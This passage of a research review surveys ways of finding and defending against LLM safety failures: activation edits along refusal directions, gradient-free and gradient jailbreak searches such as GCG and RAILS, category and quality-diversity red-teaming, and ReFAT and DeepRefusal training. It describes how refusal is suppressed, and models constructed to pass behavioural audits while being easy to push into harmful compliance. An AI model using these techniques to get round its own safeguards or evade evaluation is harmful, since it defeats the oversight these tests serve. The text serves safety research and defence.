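Tampering did at least require little computation. Optimising the changes to activations took 600 forward and 600 backward passes through the model, while GCG took 5,120 to 25,600 forward passes and a few dozen backward ones. Fine-tuning took far fewer passes than either.

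### Models one small edit away from complying

Che and colleagues tested models made with other people's methods. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) instead built models to have the kind of failure that prompt tests might miss. They define the "audit gap" as the difference between the safety that passive tests certify and the vulnerability that appears when a tester changes the model's weights or activations.

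They started with three small chat models and fine-tuned a harmful copy of each. At a middle layer, they took the difference between the two models' mean activations on harmful requests and scaled it to length one, which gives a direction $d$. They then trained a third version to refuse harmful requests in normal use but comply after the edit

$$h' = h + 0.06\,\rho\,d$$

where $\rho$ is the average length of the original model's activations at that layer. The edit therefore moves each activation by about 6% of its usual length. It had little effect on the original models.

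In ordinary tests the modified models looked as safe as the originals. They answered no more of 60 direct harmful requests, and they still answered harmless questions. A probe that the team had trained on the original models also failed to tell the two apart. The table gives the results for the original model first and the modified one second:

| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
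| Harmful answers to direct requests | 0%, 0% | 2%, 0% | 13%, 5% |
| Harmful answers after an optimised edit | 3%, 54% | 9%, 86% | 48%, 82% |
| Harmful answers after a random edit of the same size | 1%, 0% | 5%, 1% | 12%, 7% |
| Harmful answers after an edit along $d$ | 0%, 96% | 8%, 83% | 17%, 88% |
| Steps of harmful fine-tuning to reach 80% compliance | 10, 5 | 16.7, 5 | 25, 5 |

The optimised edit acts on the same layer as the training edit and has the same size limit, but the search for it doesn't use $d$. The optimised edit produced harmful answers to 54 to 86% of requests in the modified models and 3 to 48% in the originals. Random edits of the same size never exceeded 12%, which rules out the explanation that any disturbance at this layer would make the model comply.

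These tests differ in how informative they are. The edit along $d$ repeats the edit that the team trained the models to respond to, so its success only confirms that the training worked. The optimised edit is a fairer test, though it still acts at the layer that the training made vulnerable. Fine-tuning is the most independent test. When the team repeated it with harmful examples from a source they hadn't used before, the modified models still gave way sooner, after 5 to 13 steps on average, compared with 12 to 20 for the originals.

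Jiang and colleagues also propose a score for how easily an edit turns a safe reply into a harmful one. If $S$ is a reward model's rating of how harmless a reply is, $y$ the normal reply, and $y'$ the reply after an edit $\delta$, the Latent Vulnerability Score is

$$\text{LVS} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; S(y) - S(y')\big)}{\log\big(1 + \lVert \delta \rVert\big)}$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. At the edited layer, the modified models' median scores were 2.5 to 3.1 times those of the originals, although the difference was uncertain for Qwen. The team describes this as the safety lost per unit of perturbation, but the logarithm makes the score depend only weakly on the edit's size. If the harmlessness rating falls by 3, an edit of length 19 scores 1.00 and one of length 39 scores 0.81, even though the second edit is twice as large. A model that is already harmful scores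 near zero because it has no safety left to lose, so the score means little without the model's ordinary refusal rate beside it.

### What the constructed models prove

The modified models show that a model can pass these tests and still be easy to push into harmful behaviour. A safety case therefore can't assume that passing the tests makes a model hard to push, even if many models that pass are.

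Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that an existence proof can't show how common such models are or whether ordinary training ever produces one. It also can't show that tests with edits catch every failure, since a model could resist every small edit a tester tries and still fail on some prompt.

The proof is also limited in what it shows about prompts because the team's jailbreak test used only 15 prompts, made from six deliberately simple templates. On Llama, there was some sign of a problem even in this test. Five of the 15 prompts worked on the modified model and none on the original, though with so few prompts the difference could be chance. The team then ran GCG, with its usual output objective, on 25 other requests to the two Llama models. It succeeded on 52% of requests to the modified model and 16% of requests to the original. Where both searches reached their target sentence, they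 took a median of 21 steps on the modified model and 166 on the original.

GCG, a good prompt attack, revealed the difference between the models on the one architecture where Jiang and colleagues tried it. Light prompt testing missed the constructed failure, but nobody has shown that thorough prompt testing would miss it. The team didn't run a text search with an internal objective, so their study doesn't show whether one would have found the failure faster than GCG did.

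Reading the modified models' activations at the edited layer would have exposed that they differed from the original model, so the claim that an audit must change the model, not just observe it, is also a little too strong. At the last token of the prompt, those activations lay 98 to 99% of the way from the original model's average to the harmful copy's. An outside tester would need a harmful copy for comparison, but anyone with the weights could fine-tune one with few resources.

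The team also copied the modified models' middle-layer activations into the unmodified originals, which then gave harmful answers to 17% of requests on Gemma, 55% on Llama and 43% on Qwen. In a control that copied in the originals' own activations, the rates were 0%, 2% and 13%. The harmful behaviour therefore depends partly on the activations themselves and not only on what the modified models' later layers do with them. These results do not establish whether a user's text can produce such activations in an original model.

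### How hard to push

Jiang and colleagues ran the same kind of test with 60 harmful requests on five released models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They had no harmful copies of these models, so they used each model's refusal direction for the directed edit. On Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3 8B and a version of Llama-3 8B with hardened activations, the optimised edit worked on at most one request.

Only Qwen2.5-7B showed a clear effect. A 6% push away from refusal led to 16 harmful answers, compared with 8 for a random push of the same size. The optimised edit led to 14 compared with 9, a difference that could be due to chance. The fifth model, a version of Llama-3 8B that its developers had trained not to refuse, complied with most requests whatever the team did to it.

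The survey therefore found little, and five models are too few to show much about how common the audit gap is. Its results also depend on the size of the edit. A 6% push at one layer is a much weaker intervention than the directional ablation that Arditi and colleagues applied at every layer, which did lower refusals in Llama and Gemma models.

Larger edits easily produce failures, but the failures are harder to interpret. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, added noise to the activations of one layer at a time in 12 open models as the models wrote their replies. They rescaled the noise to match the mean and spread of the activation it disturbed. This keeps the text coherent, but it also makes the noise vector the same length as the activation vector, or about 17 times as large as a 6% push.

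| Model | Random noise, best layer | Random noise, any layer | Gradient-based edit, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45% | 89% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 96% | 82% |

Random noise at the most sensitive layer made these chat models comply with more than 40% of harmful requests. The rates for any layer are much higher because they count a request as a success if noise works at even one of about 30 layers, which gives each request about 30 chances. A gradient-based edit succeeded on 74% of requests on Qwen and 82% on Llama, which is 29 and 41 points higher than noise at the most sensitive layer. Only this difference is evidence of a vulnerable direction. Without the random control, a tester might have attributed the edit's full success rate to the choice of direction.

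Gu and colleagues show that refusal breaks under disturbances as large as the signal itself. They describe these edits as small and conclude that safety training is shallow, but the rescaling makes "small" a poor description, and it isn't obvious that a well-made model should withstand disturbances of that size. Engineers can design a building for a multiple of the load they roughly expect it to carry, but testers of language models have no agreed equivalent, because nobody knows how large an edit corresponds to the worst thing a prompt can do.

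### Ranking models from their activations

A developer comparing several versions of a model may not need to find specific failures. An internal measurement could still be useful if it ranks the versions in the same order as resource-intensive prompt tests would. *N-GLARE* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a measurement, which works without generating replies or changing the model.

N-GLARE records how a model's activations move over the course of four kinds of conversation: ordinary ones ($B$), jailbreaks ($J$), the same harmful requests put plainly ($P$), and jailbreaks in which the team has replaced the model's replies with refusals ($R$). At each stage it measures the angle between the activations' movement and the direction that leads away from ordinary conversation. It then calculates how much the distribution of these angles differs between two kinds of conversation, using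 a standard measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $D(J,B)$ is the total difference between jailbreaks and ordinary conversations, and $D_s(J,R)$ the difference between jailbreaks and refusals at stage $s$, the safety score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{D(J,B)}{D(P,B)} \;+\; \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\min_s D_s(J,R)}{\max_s D_s(J,R)}$$

The first ratio is high if a disguised harmful request affects the activations about as strongly as a plain one, which suggests that the model still detects the harm. The second is high if the model's state stays distinct from the refusing state throughout the conversation, including near the end.

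Lin and colleagues compared N-GLARE's score with the results of about 20 prompt attacks on more than 40 models. They report that the two rankings of models agreed closely within model families and less closely, but still significantly, over larger sets of models. N-GLARE used less than 1% of the resources needed to run the attacks. Changing the set of jailbreak conversations altered its ranking somewhat, with an average correlation of about 0.72 between the old and new rankings.

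There are also large exceptions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had one of the best results in the study under the prompt attacks, about 80 out of 100, but one of the lowest N-GLARE scores, so a developer who relied on N-GLARE would have rejected it.

This is evidence that activations contain much of the information that prompt tests measure, but not that they reveal anything more, because Lin and colleagues treat the prompt test results as the correct answer. A measurement that agreed perfectly with those results would miss every failure the prompt tests miss. N-GLARE also needs a supply of jailbreak conversations, so it can't discover a new kind of attack.

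One experiment goes beyond agreement. The team fine-tuned a model to become less safe and tracked it during training. In about three quarters of the runs, the internal measurement changed several training steps before the refusal rate did, which would give a developer an early warning. But the internal measurement changed at about the same time as the rate of unsafe answers, so the warning may be more about how the model phrases its replies than how much harm it does.

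### Rare answers to ordinary prompts

An activation edit is easiest to defend as a test when the failure it exposes also occurs without the edit. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses edits along the refusal direction to study such failures. A language model's output is partly random, so a request that it refuses 9,999 times may still get a harmful answer the next time. Most prompt tests submit each request only once, so they can miss these rare answers.

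The team gave five chat models 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave its single most likely answer. When the team sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. The share rose from 1.0% to 27% for Phi-4 and from 0.3% to 18% for Olmo-3-7B.

With so many answers to judge, a judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would make a model that never misbehaved appear to fail on 63% of requests. The result for Olmo-3 suggests the judge errs less often than that. If it errs equally often on every model, its mistakes can account for at most 18 of Llama's 74 points.

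Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is too expensive for routine testing, so the team used a method called importance sampling. They edit the model along its refusal direction to make harmful answers common, then correct for the edit. If $p(y)$ is the probability that the original model gives answer $y$, $q(y)$ the probability that the edited model gives it, and $h(y)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, then

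$$P(\text{harmful}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\, h(y)\right]$$

Suppose the original model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 times and the edited model once in five. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would probably contain no harmful ones, while 500 from the edited model would contain about 100. If each of those harmful answers is 2,000 times less likely under the original model, each counts as 1/2,000 of an answer. The estimated rate for the original model is then $100 \times 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001$, which matches its true rate of once in 10,000.

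Most activation edits can produce failures that no real user would see. The correction addresses this because an answer that only the edited model would give has a very small $p(y)$ and adds almost nothing to the estimate. The method can still go wrong if the edited model rarely gives the original model's harmful answers, because the estimate then depends on a few answers with very large weights. To limit this, the team keeps the edited model close to the original, for example by mixing the two models' predictions. In their tests, the estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

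Of the studies that test models from the inside, this one gives the most direct evidence that a concept direction can help reveal failures that ordinary prompt tests miss. The failures occur in the unedited model, and the edit makes them much easier to measure. But they are rare answers to prompts the tester already has, whereas a text search looks for new prompts. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rephrasing, with no attacker involved, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be far too low for another.

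## Failures that a search along known directions can miss

Angell and colleagues could measure rare harmful answers because they already had a direction that controls refusal. A text search with an internal objective also needs a direction, so it can look only for failures that someone has already represented as a direction. Any mistake in the direction carries over to the search.

### Failures without a direction

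A difference of means requires examples of the concept, so a tester needs examples of a failure, or of something close to it, before the search can start. Refusal is an easy case because long lists of harmful requests exist, but there is no such list for a failure that nobody has thought of. In ContextBench, the internal search came close to the audit trigger only with a probe trained on examples of that trigger.

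Sparse autoencoder latents look like a way round this, since an autoencoder learns thousands of directions without labels. But the tester still has to choose which ones to optimise. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* picks its refusal latents by comparing how often each latent $j$ is active on requests that the model refused and on harmless requests that it answered:

$$\Delta_j = f_j(\text{refused}) - f_j(\text{answered})$$

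A latent that is active on 80% of the refused requests and 10% of the answered ones scores 0.7. Adding the average direction of the ten top-scoring latents increased refusals much more than adding random latents did. Latents can therefore be used to steer refusal, but calculating the score requires examples of both behaviours, as a difference of means does.

A tester without examples could search the latents' labels instead, but labels can be misleading. In the same study, a language model wrote the labels, and it gave several latents a label about harm on one dataset and a label about the model's abilities on another. The tester could also optimise an input for each latent and read the replies, but this requires a separate search for every latent. Neither approach helps if the autoencoder has missed the relevant information, as the Gaperon autoencoders did when Antoun and colleagues trained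 them on text without the triggers.

### Several refusal directions

Even for refusal, one direction may not be enough. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found refusal directions by gradient descent instead of subtracting means. Their loss rewards the three effects that Arditi and colleagues also required: ablating the direction stops refusals, adding it causes them, and ablating it barely affects harmless requests. The team then looked for sets of perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$ for which every combination

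$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

has these effects. The combinations form a cone. The team found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew.

Two perpendicular directions can still be part of the same mechanism. Ablating one leaves the projection on the other unchanged at that layer, but later layers can mix the two. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this mixing, so they set a stricter condition that ablating one direction must leave the activations' cosine with the other unchanged at every layer. They still found several refusal directions that roughly met it. Each new direction tended to suppress refusal less than the one before, but on Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of them together worked better than ablating the usual difference-of-means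 direction.

If a model refuses whenever either of two mechanisms is active, a search that suppresses only one will fail, and a tester could wrongly conclude that no text works. The fix is simple once the directions are known, because the loss can penalise all of them:

$$L = \sum_i (b_i \cdot h)^2$$

Some evidence suggests that text can move activations along these extra directions. The team ran GCG with its usual output objective plus a term for suppressing one direction that was independent of the difference of means. The resulting suffixes greatly weakened that direction and succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did. The output objective may account for some of those successes, so the experiment doesn't establish how much suppressing the direction helps.

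Researchers also disagree about the geometry of refusal. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) finds several closely aligned refusal directions and treats them as parts of one curved region rather than the edges of a cone. If that is right, a good average direction would capture most of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* supports this view. On a test set covering 11 kinds of refusal, ablating the direction for any single kind stopped at most 14% of refusals on Gemma and 39% on Llama. Ablating one direction computed from a mixture of all 11 stopped 81% on Gemma and 70% on Llama. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the single-kind figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's own statement that ablating the safety direction makes safety refusals collapse. Still, a tester may gain more from a varied set of examples than from more directions.

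A prompt can also suppress refusal indirectly, by changing something that refusal depends on, such as the model's persona. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) computes a direction for a persona that makes the model comply. Its cosine with the refusal direction is only −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model. Moving an activation 10 units along the persona direction therefore directly lowers its projection onto the refusal direction by only 1.8 or 2.8 units, and the rest of the effect on refusal has to come through later layers. A search that measures this projection at only one layer could underrate such prompts. Measuring it at later layers too gives the search a better chance of noticing them.

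### Non-linear probes

Refusal might not correspond to a set of directions. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Field and Casper (2024) collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts on Gemma 7B from 35 methods. They trained two probes, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict from the prompt's activations which attempts would succeed. They then edited the activations at one layer to move each probe's prediction towards success, limiting the edits so that the model's score on a general knowledge test didn't fall.

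| Edit | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| Guided by the linear probe | 26% |
| Guided by the non-linear probe | 74% |

The linear probe was the more accurate classifier (93% compared with 87%), so this is another case where the best detector was not the best guide for an edit. Kirch and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks depend on non-linear features. This is plausible because a linear probe's gradient is the same vector $w$ for every activation, while a non-linear probe can push each activation in a different direction.

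But the two edits differed in more than the probe. The linear edit added a fixed vector, while the non-linear one took dozens of gradient steps for each new token, using a loss the team chose after trying several. The linear probe also predicted jailbreak success rather than refusal. Arditi and colleagues had already suppressed refusal in Gemma 7B with a purely linear edit, so the 26% is a poor measure of what linear methods can do.

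A text search can use a non-linear probe as easily as a linear one, since GCG needs only a gradient. The probes' poor accuracy on unfamiliar attacks is a more serious problem for coverage. When the team left one attack method out of the training data and tested the probes on it, the linear probe averaged 64% accuracy and the non-linear one 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. A search guided by such a probe would probably rediscover the kinds of attack in the probe's training data.

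### Harmfulness and refusal

A model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it, and can refuse one that it represents as harmless. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the template that follows it. Harmful requests that the model had accepted lay closer to other harmful requests at the first position, but closer to accepted harmless requests at the second. They therefore took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second.

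Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone don't show how the two differ. Zhao and colleagues instead appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and required the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". This is good evidence that the directions have different effects, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's assessment of harm unchanged, because a push towards refusing could also favour the word "No".

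The difference matters because jailbreaks don't all suppress the same thing. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured successful attacks of three kinds near the end of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Attack | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning the model a persona | Active | Suppressed |
| Rewriting by another language model | Suppressed | Active |
| Disguising the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

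Suppose a harmful request has a projection of 2 on both the refusal direction and the harmfulness direction. A persona prompt lowers the refusal projection to −1. A rewritten prompt raises the refusal projection to 3 but lowers the harmfulness projection to −1. Both prompts get a harmful answer, but a search that minimises the refusal projection would choose the persona prompt and rank the rewritten one below the original request.

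The result for rewriting needs confirmation, though. Yu and colleagues found earlier that this kind of attack lowers the refusal component, and one summary in *HARC* describes successful attacks in general as suppressing refusal. The choice of layer may explain some of the disagreement. Chua and colleagues found that the two directions are closely aligned in the middle of the model and separate only in later layers, so a search that targets a middle layer may suppress both at once.

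A tester can also run a second search along the harmfulness direction, which takes little extra work because the same prompts supply both directions. One harmfulness direction may not be enough, since Zhao and colleagues found that these directions vary more between categories of harm than refusal directions do. The tester could also score activations during the reply. In the experiment on Llama, the harmfulness signal returned strongly for the persona and rewriting attacks once the model was writing its answer, and more weakly for the code attack. A search for prompts that cause this signal would not need to assume how they get past refusal, but it would have to generate part of a reply for every candidate.

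### Searching for categories of ordinary queries

Even with a perfect direction, an internal search returns specific strings that users are unlikely to type. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026) found in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* that a filter calibrated on real users' prompts stopped most GCG suffixes. Fluency penalties and word substitution make the text more natural, and strange text is still a threat if an attacker is willing to paste it. But a developer looking for failures that ordinary users will encounter needs a different kind of search.

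*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026), work for the Anthropic Fellows Program, proposes a method that searches for categories of queries, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." A category matters more than a single string because many users may send queries in it. If one query in a million falls into a category and half of the answers to those queries are bad, 100 million queries will produce about 50 bad answers.

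The team first collected 1.4 million public user queries and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet describe the attributes of each. With this data they trained one language model to propose realistic categories and another to write realistic queries $x_i$ for a given category. The model under test gives an answer $y_i$ to each query, and a reward model $r$ rates how badly the answer violates a chosen principle, such as "The assistant should not be sexist." The score of a category $c$ is the average over $k$ queries:

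$$R(c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(x_i, y_i)$$

Rahn and colleagues search for high-scoring categories in two ways. Category-Level RL uses reinforcement learning to train the model that proposes categories but not the query writer, so the queries stay natural. Query-Category Iteration keeps a pool of the worst exchanges so far, asks a strong language model what the queries have in common, and tests new queries that share some of those attributes. Both methods use only the target's replies, so they also work on closed models.

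The team compared both with drawing categories at random, allowing every method 102,400 queries to the target. These are the scores of the best category found for the principle against supporting illegal behaviour:

| Target | Random | Category-Level RL | Query-Category Iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.25 | 3.21 | 1.58 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −2.26 | 2.15 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 30B | −2.73 | 1.86 | 1.27 |
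| GPT-4.1 Mini | −1.63 | 2.40 | 2.13 |

The reward model was trained on pairwise comparisons, so differences in score translate into odds. A gap of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1 that the judge would rate the higher-scoring exchange as the worse violation. Query-Category Iteration and reinforcement learning both clearly beat random sampling, and on Llama they did so for all 12 principles. Query-Category Iteration usually found good categories with fewer queries, while reinforcement learning often reached slightly higher final scores.

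The scores don't measure the share of answers that violate a principle. The same reward model guides the search and grades the result, so some of the gain may come from that model's errors. The comparison also allowed queries that ask openly for bad behaviour. To find more surprising failures, the team added a filter that gives such queries the lowest possible score.

With the filter, they found that Llama 3.1 8B often predicted that AI would rule humanity when asked in Chinese for a long-range timeline of technology. Claude Opus 4.1, asked for business ideas in the unofficial but legal grey market for cars, suggested staging accidents for insurance fraud. Claude Sonnet 4, asked for an essay about the Spring Festival, described a childhood in China as its own. A search along the refusal direction would probably miss all of these, because the queries are harmless and the models should have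 answered them better rather than refused.

The queries in these categories resemble what users write, and Rahn and colleagues contrast them with the adversarial strings that prompt optimisation finds. The method's score doesn't have to come from the reply, however. A tester with a suitable direction could instead average the projection onto that direction over each category's queries, which would combine an internal objective with natural text.

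### Mapping failures instead of seeking the worst

Category search still returns the worst category it can find. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) instead try to find as many different failures as possible. They use MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity algorithm that keeps the best result of each kind rather than the best overall. Each kind is one of 625 cells in a grid, where one axis measures how indirectly a prompt makes its request and the other how much authority it claims. The algorithm repeatedly picks a stored prompt, alters it, has judges score the model's reply for ten types of harm, and keeps the new prompt if it scores higher than the one in its cell.

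Each method had 15,000 queries. A cell counts as a failure if its worst reply scores above 0.5 out of 1. In PAIR and TAP, another language model rewrites the prompt.

| Method | Llama-3 8B: cells filled | Failures | gpt-oss-20B: cells filled | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | 5% | 30 | 1% | 3 |
| GCG | 7% | 173 | 35% | 0 |
| TAP | 42% | 255 | 26% | 68 |
| PAIR | 61% | 291 | 63% | 73 |
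| MAP-Elites | 63% | 370 | 36% | 146 |

MAP-Elites found the most failures on both models. On gpt-oss-20B it found twice as many as PAIR while filling far fewer cells. Every method reached the maximum severity on Llama-3 8B, so comparing their worst failures would have shown no difference.

At least one number in the table must be wrong. GCG filled 7.2% of 625 cells on Llama-3 8B, which is 45, and 45 cells can't contain 173 failures. The count also favours MAP-Elites, because only MAP-Elites was designed to spread its prompts over this grid. Each cell represents a style of prompt rather than a fault in the model, so prompts in neighbouring cells may exploit the same weakness, and prompts in a single cell may exploit several. Munshi and colleagues call the share of filled cells "behavioral coverage", but that includes cells where the model behaved well, so it isn't the share of failures found.

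On GPT-5 Mini, no method scored above 0.50, which the team describes as a hard ceiling. The scoring may partly explain this. According to the listed settings, the score weights the judges' votes and their probabilities equally, so a reply that neither judge voted unsafe would probably score at most 0.50, however many prompts the search tried. Still, no method produced a clear failure, which is good news for that model.

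### RAILS: a search without gradients

RAILS, the method from Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, shows how far a token-level search can get without gradients or activations. It reads only next-token probabilities. Each round makes random token swaps in a suffix, tests them, and keeps the best. The usual output objective averages over all the words of a target reply, so a suffix can score well on later words even if the model would never write the first. RAILS adds a stricter loss for each target token $y_k$:

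$$\ell_k = \begin{cases} C & \text{if the model's own reply departs from the target before token } k \\ -\log p(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt with its suffix and $C$ is a large penalty, so progress on later words matters little until the search gets the first word right.

RAILS also saves every suffix it tests. When the search ends, it selects some suffixes with the lowest loss and some from different stages of the search, has a judge check the source model's full replies to them, and keeps the suffixes that worked. On Llama-2 7B it succeeded on 90.2% of HarmBench requests, compared with 43.9% for GCG.

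Most of that advantage comes from the final selection. With equal computing budgets and a single suffix chosen by its loss, plain random search succeeded on 42% of requests and GCG on 45%, a difference within the margin of error. Selecting from the saved suffixes raised the rate for random search to 77%, even without the stricter loss. An internal search could and probably should use the same selection step, since a low internal loss doesn't guarantee success either.

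RAILS needs no gradients, so it can optimise one suffix on several models that divide text into different tokens. Suffixes made on Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen worked on 82.9% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 51.2% to Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only 12.2% to GPT-4 Turbo. Replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3 raised the GPT-4 Turbo rate to 22.0% and lowered the other two. All three targets are old, so these rates are weak evidence about current services.

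Nurlanov and colleagues sorted the suffixes into six recurring strategies, such as role-play and unusual formatting. This suggests variety, but the groups describe how the text looks, and nobody tested whether suffixes from different groups exploit different faults.

### The missing comparison

Winninger et al., Cakar et al. and Mura et al. compare internal and output objectives by success rate. Munshi et al. count distinct failures, but their only attack that uses the model's weights is GCG with an output objective. None of these studies counts the distinct failures that each approach finds with equal resources, so none can show whether internal objectives give better coverage.

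A fair experiment would run the same search from the same starting texts with several objectives: a reply that opens by agreeing, the refusal direction, a set of refusal and harmfulness directions, and a random direction as a control. It would also include category search and MAP-Elites, since the best output-level method may not resemble GCG. Each method would get several runs and the same total amount of computing, including the computing used to find directions and train reward models. The same judge would grade the full replies from every method.

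Deciding whether two successful prompts exploit the same failure is the hard part. Wording is a poor guide, and grouping prompts by their activations would favour the internal methods. A better test is to train a copy of the model to resist one group of attacks, check that it still answers harmless requests, and see which other attacks stop working. If one narrow change to the model stops several attacks, they probably exploit the same failure. A broad change could also stop unrelated attacks, so the test would need to use the smallest change that works.

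The overlap between methods would be as informative as the totals. Suppose the internal search finds 20 distinct failures, the output search finds 15, and 10 appear in both lists. Together they have found 25. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from two samples in the same way, with $n_1$ and $n_2$ for the sizes of the samples and $m$ for the overlap:

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30$$

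This suggests that both methods missed about five failures. The formula assumes that the two methods find failures independently. In practice both would probably find the easy ones, which would inflate the overlap and make the estimate too low. Planting failures of known difficulty in the same models would directly check the estimate.

An internal search could be worth running even if it found fewer failures than the output search, as long as it found some that the output search missed. If the developer is concerned with ordinary users, the experiment should also count how many of those failures recur when a language model writes natural queries on the same subject.

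## Whether training against internal attacks protects against prompts

Several teams building defences have run a version of the retraining test for shared failures. They train a model to withstand an internal attack, such as ablation of the refusal direction, and then attack it with prompts not used in training. If the internal attack is a proxy for many prompt attacks, those prompts should fail too.

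### Refusing without the refusal direction

Yu and colleagues found that four kinds of jailbreak all shift activations against the refusal direction, and they built a defence on that finding. Ordinary adversarial training has to keep generating attack prompts against the current version of the model, and each prompt takes a long search. Their defence, refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), replaces the search with an activation edit.

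Every few training steps, the team computes a new refusal direction for each layer from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, because the direction moves as the weights change. About half the time, they remove the refusal component from the activations of harmful requests and train the model to refuse anyway. The model has to rely on whatever other signs of harm remain. Harmless requests pass through unedited and keep their helpful answers. If $x$ is a harmful request with refusal $y$, $u$ a harmless request with helpful answer $v$, $h'$ the ablated activations and $p$ the chance of ablation, the loss is

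$$L = -p \log P(y \mid h'(x)) - (1-p)\log P(y \mid h(x)) - \log P(v \mid h(u))$$

Once training ends, the model runs normally, with no edits.

Yu and colleagues also trained versions on the same examples without any ablation, so the difference between the two shows what the internal attack adds. In this table of attack success rates, averaged over three judges, the version without ablation comes first and ReFAT second:

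| Attack | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 28%, 13% | 58%, 17% | 55%, 12% |
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 29%, 12% | 43%, 22% | 30%, 9% |
| AutoDAN | 1%, 1% | 50%, 29% | 12%, 7% |
| Handwritten templates | 7%, 6% | 15%, 7% | 10%, 10% |
| Ablation of the refusal direction | 51%, 10% | 70%, 21% | 44%, 19% |

Training against ablation more than halved GCG's success rate on every model, although the training data contained no GCG prompts. This is the best evidence that an internal attack can replace prompts in training. But the team had analysed all four of the tested prompt attacks before designing ReFAT, so the test is weaker evidence about new kinds of attack.

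The team also argues that ablation approximates the worst possible perturbation. They compared the refusal direction with 99 random directions, and refusal directions from the last few layers were among the most damaging. This is a weak test, because a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any direction that affects the model's behaviour. A perturbation found by gradient descent could be much more damaging.

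ReFAT needs far less compute than R2D2, which trains on GCG prompts. Each weight update takes about 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass with ReFAT, compared with 2,566 forward and six backward passes with R2D2. That is roughly a thousand times fewer passes in total (the paper's figure of 1,700 matches forward passes alone). ReFAT had little effect on ordinary usefulness. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, changed by less than a point on all three models. Compliance with harmless prompts that sound harmful fell from 92% to 88% on Mistral and hardly changed on the other two.

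The GCG prompts that still worked on the ReFAT version of Llama-3 often made it respond in another language or in slang. Yu and colleagues suspect this is because the harmless instructions used to compute the refusal direction were too uniform in language and style.

### Random ablation across layers and tokens

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, extend the idea in a method called DeepRefusal. They compute one refusal direction $d$ before training and keep it. During training they make a random choice for each layer, $q_l$, and another for each token within it, $m_{l,t}$, and ablate only where both equal 1:

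$$h'_{l,t} = h_{l,t} - q_l\, m_{l,t}\,(d \cdot h_{l,t})\,d$$

The ablation covers both the request and the reply, so the model learns to recover its refusal at many points. The team also trains the model to switch to a refusal after a harmful answer has already begun.

They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On Llama-3 8B they also trained with each ingredient alone, which gives the most informative result in the paper:

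| Training | GCG | Request disguised as code | Harmful answer already begun | Refusal direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24% | 87% | 87% | 93% |
| Refusals only | 62% | 59% | 83% | 84% |
| Refusals and begun answers | 50% | 47% | 3% | 78% |
| Refusals and random ablation | 50% | 5% | 84% | 0% |
| All three | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When trained with random ablation but no begun answers, the model resisted ablation completely, and the code attack nearly stopped working. GCG still worked half the time, more often than on the original model, so resistance to the internal attack carried over to the code attack but not to GCG. Training with both random ablation and begun answers lowered GCG's success rate to 2%, far lower than with either alone, perhaps because GCG works partly by making the model begin its reply by agreeing.

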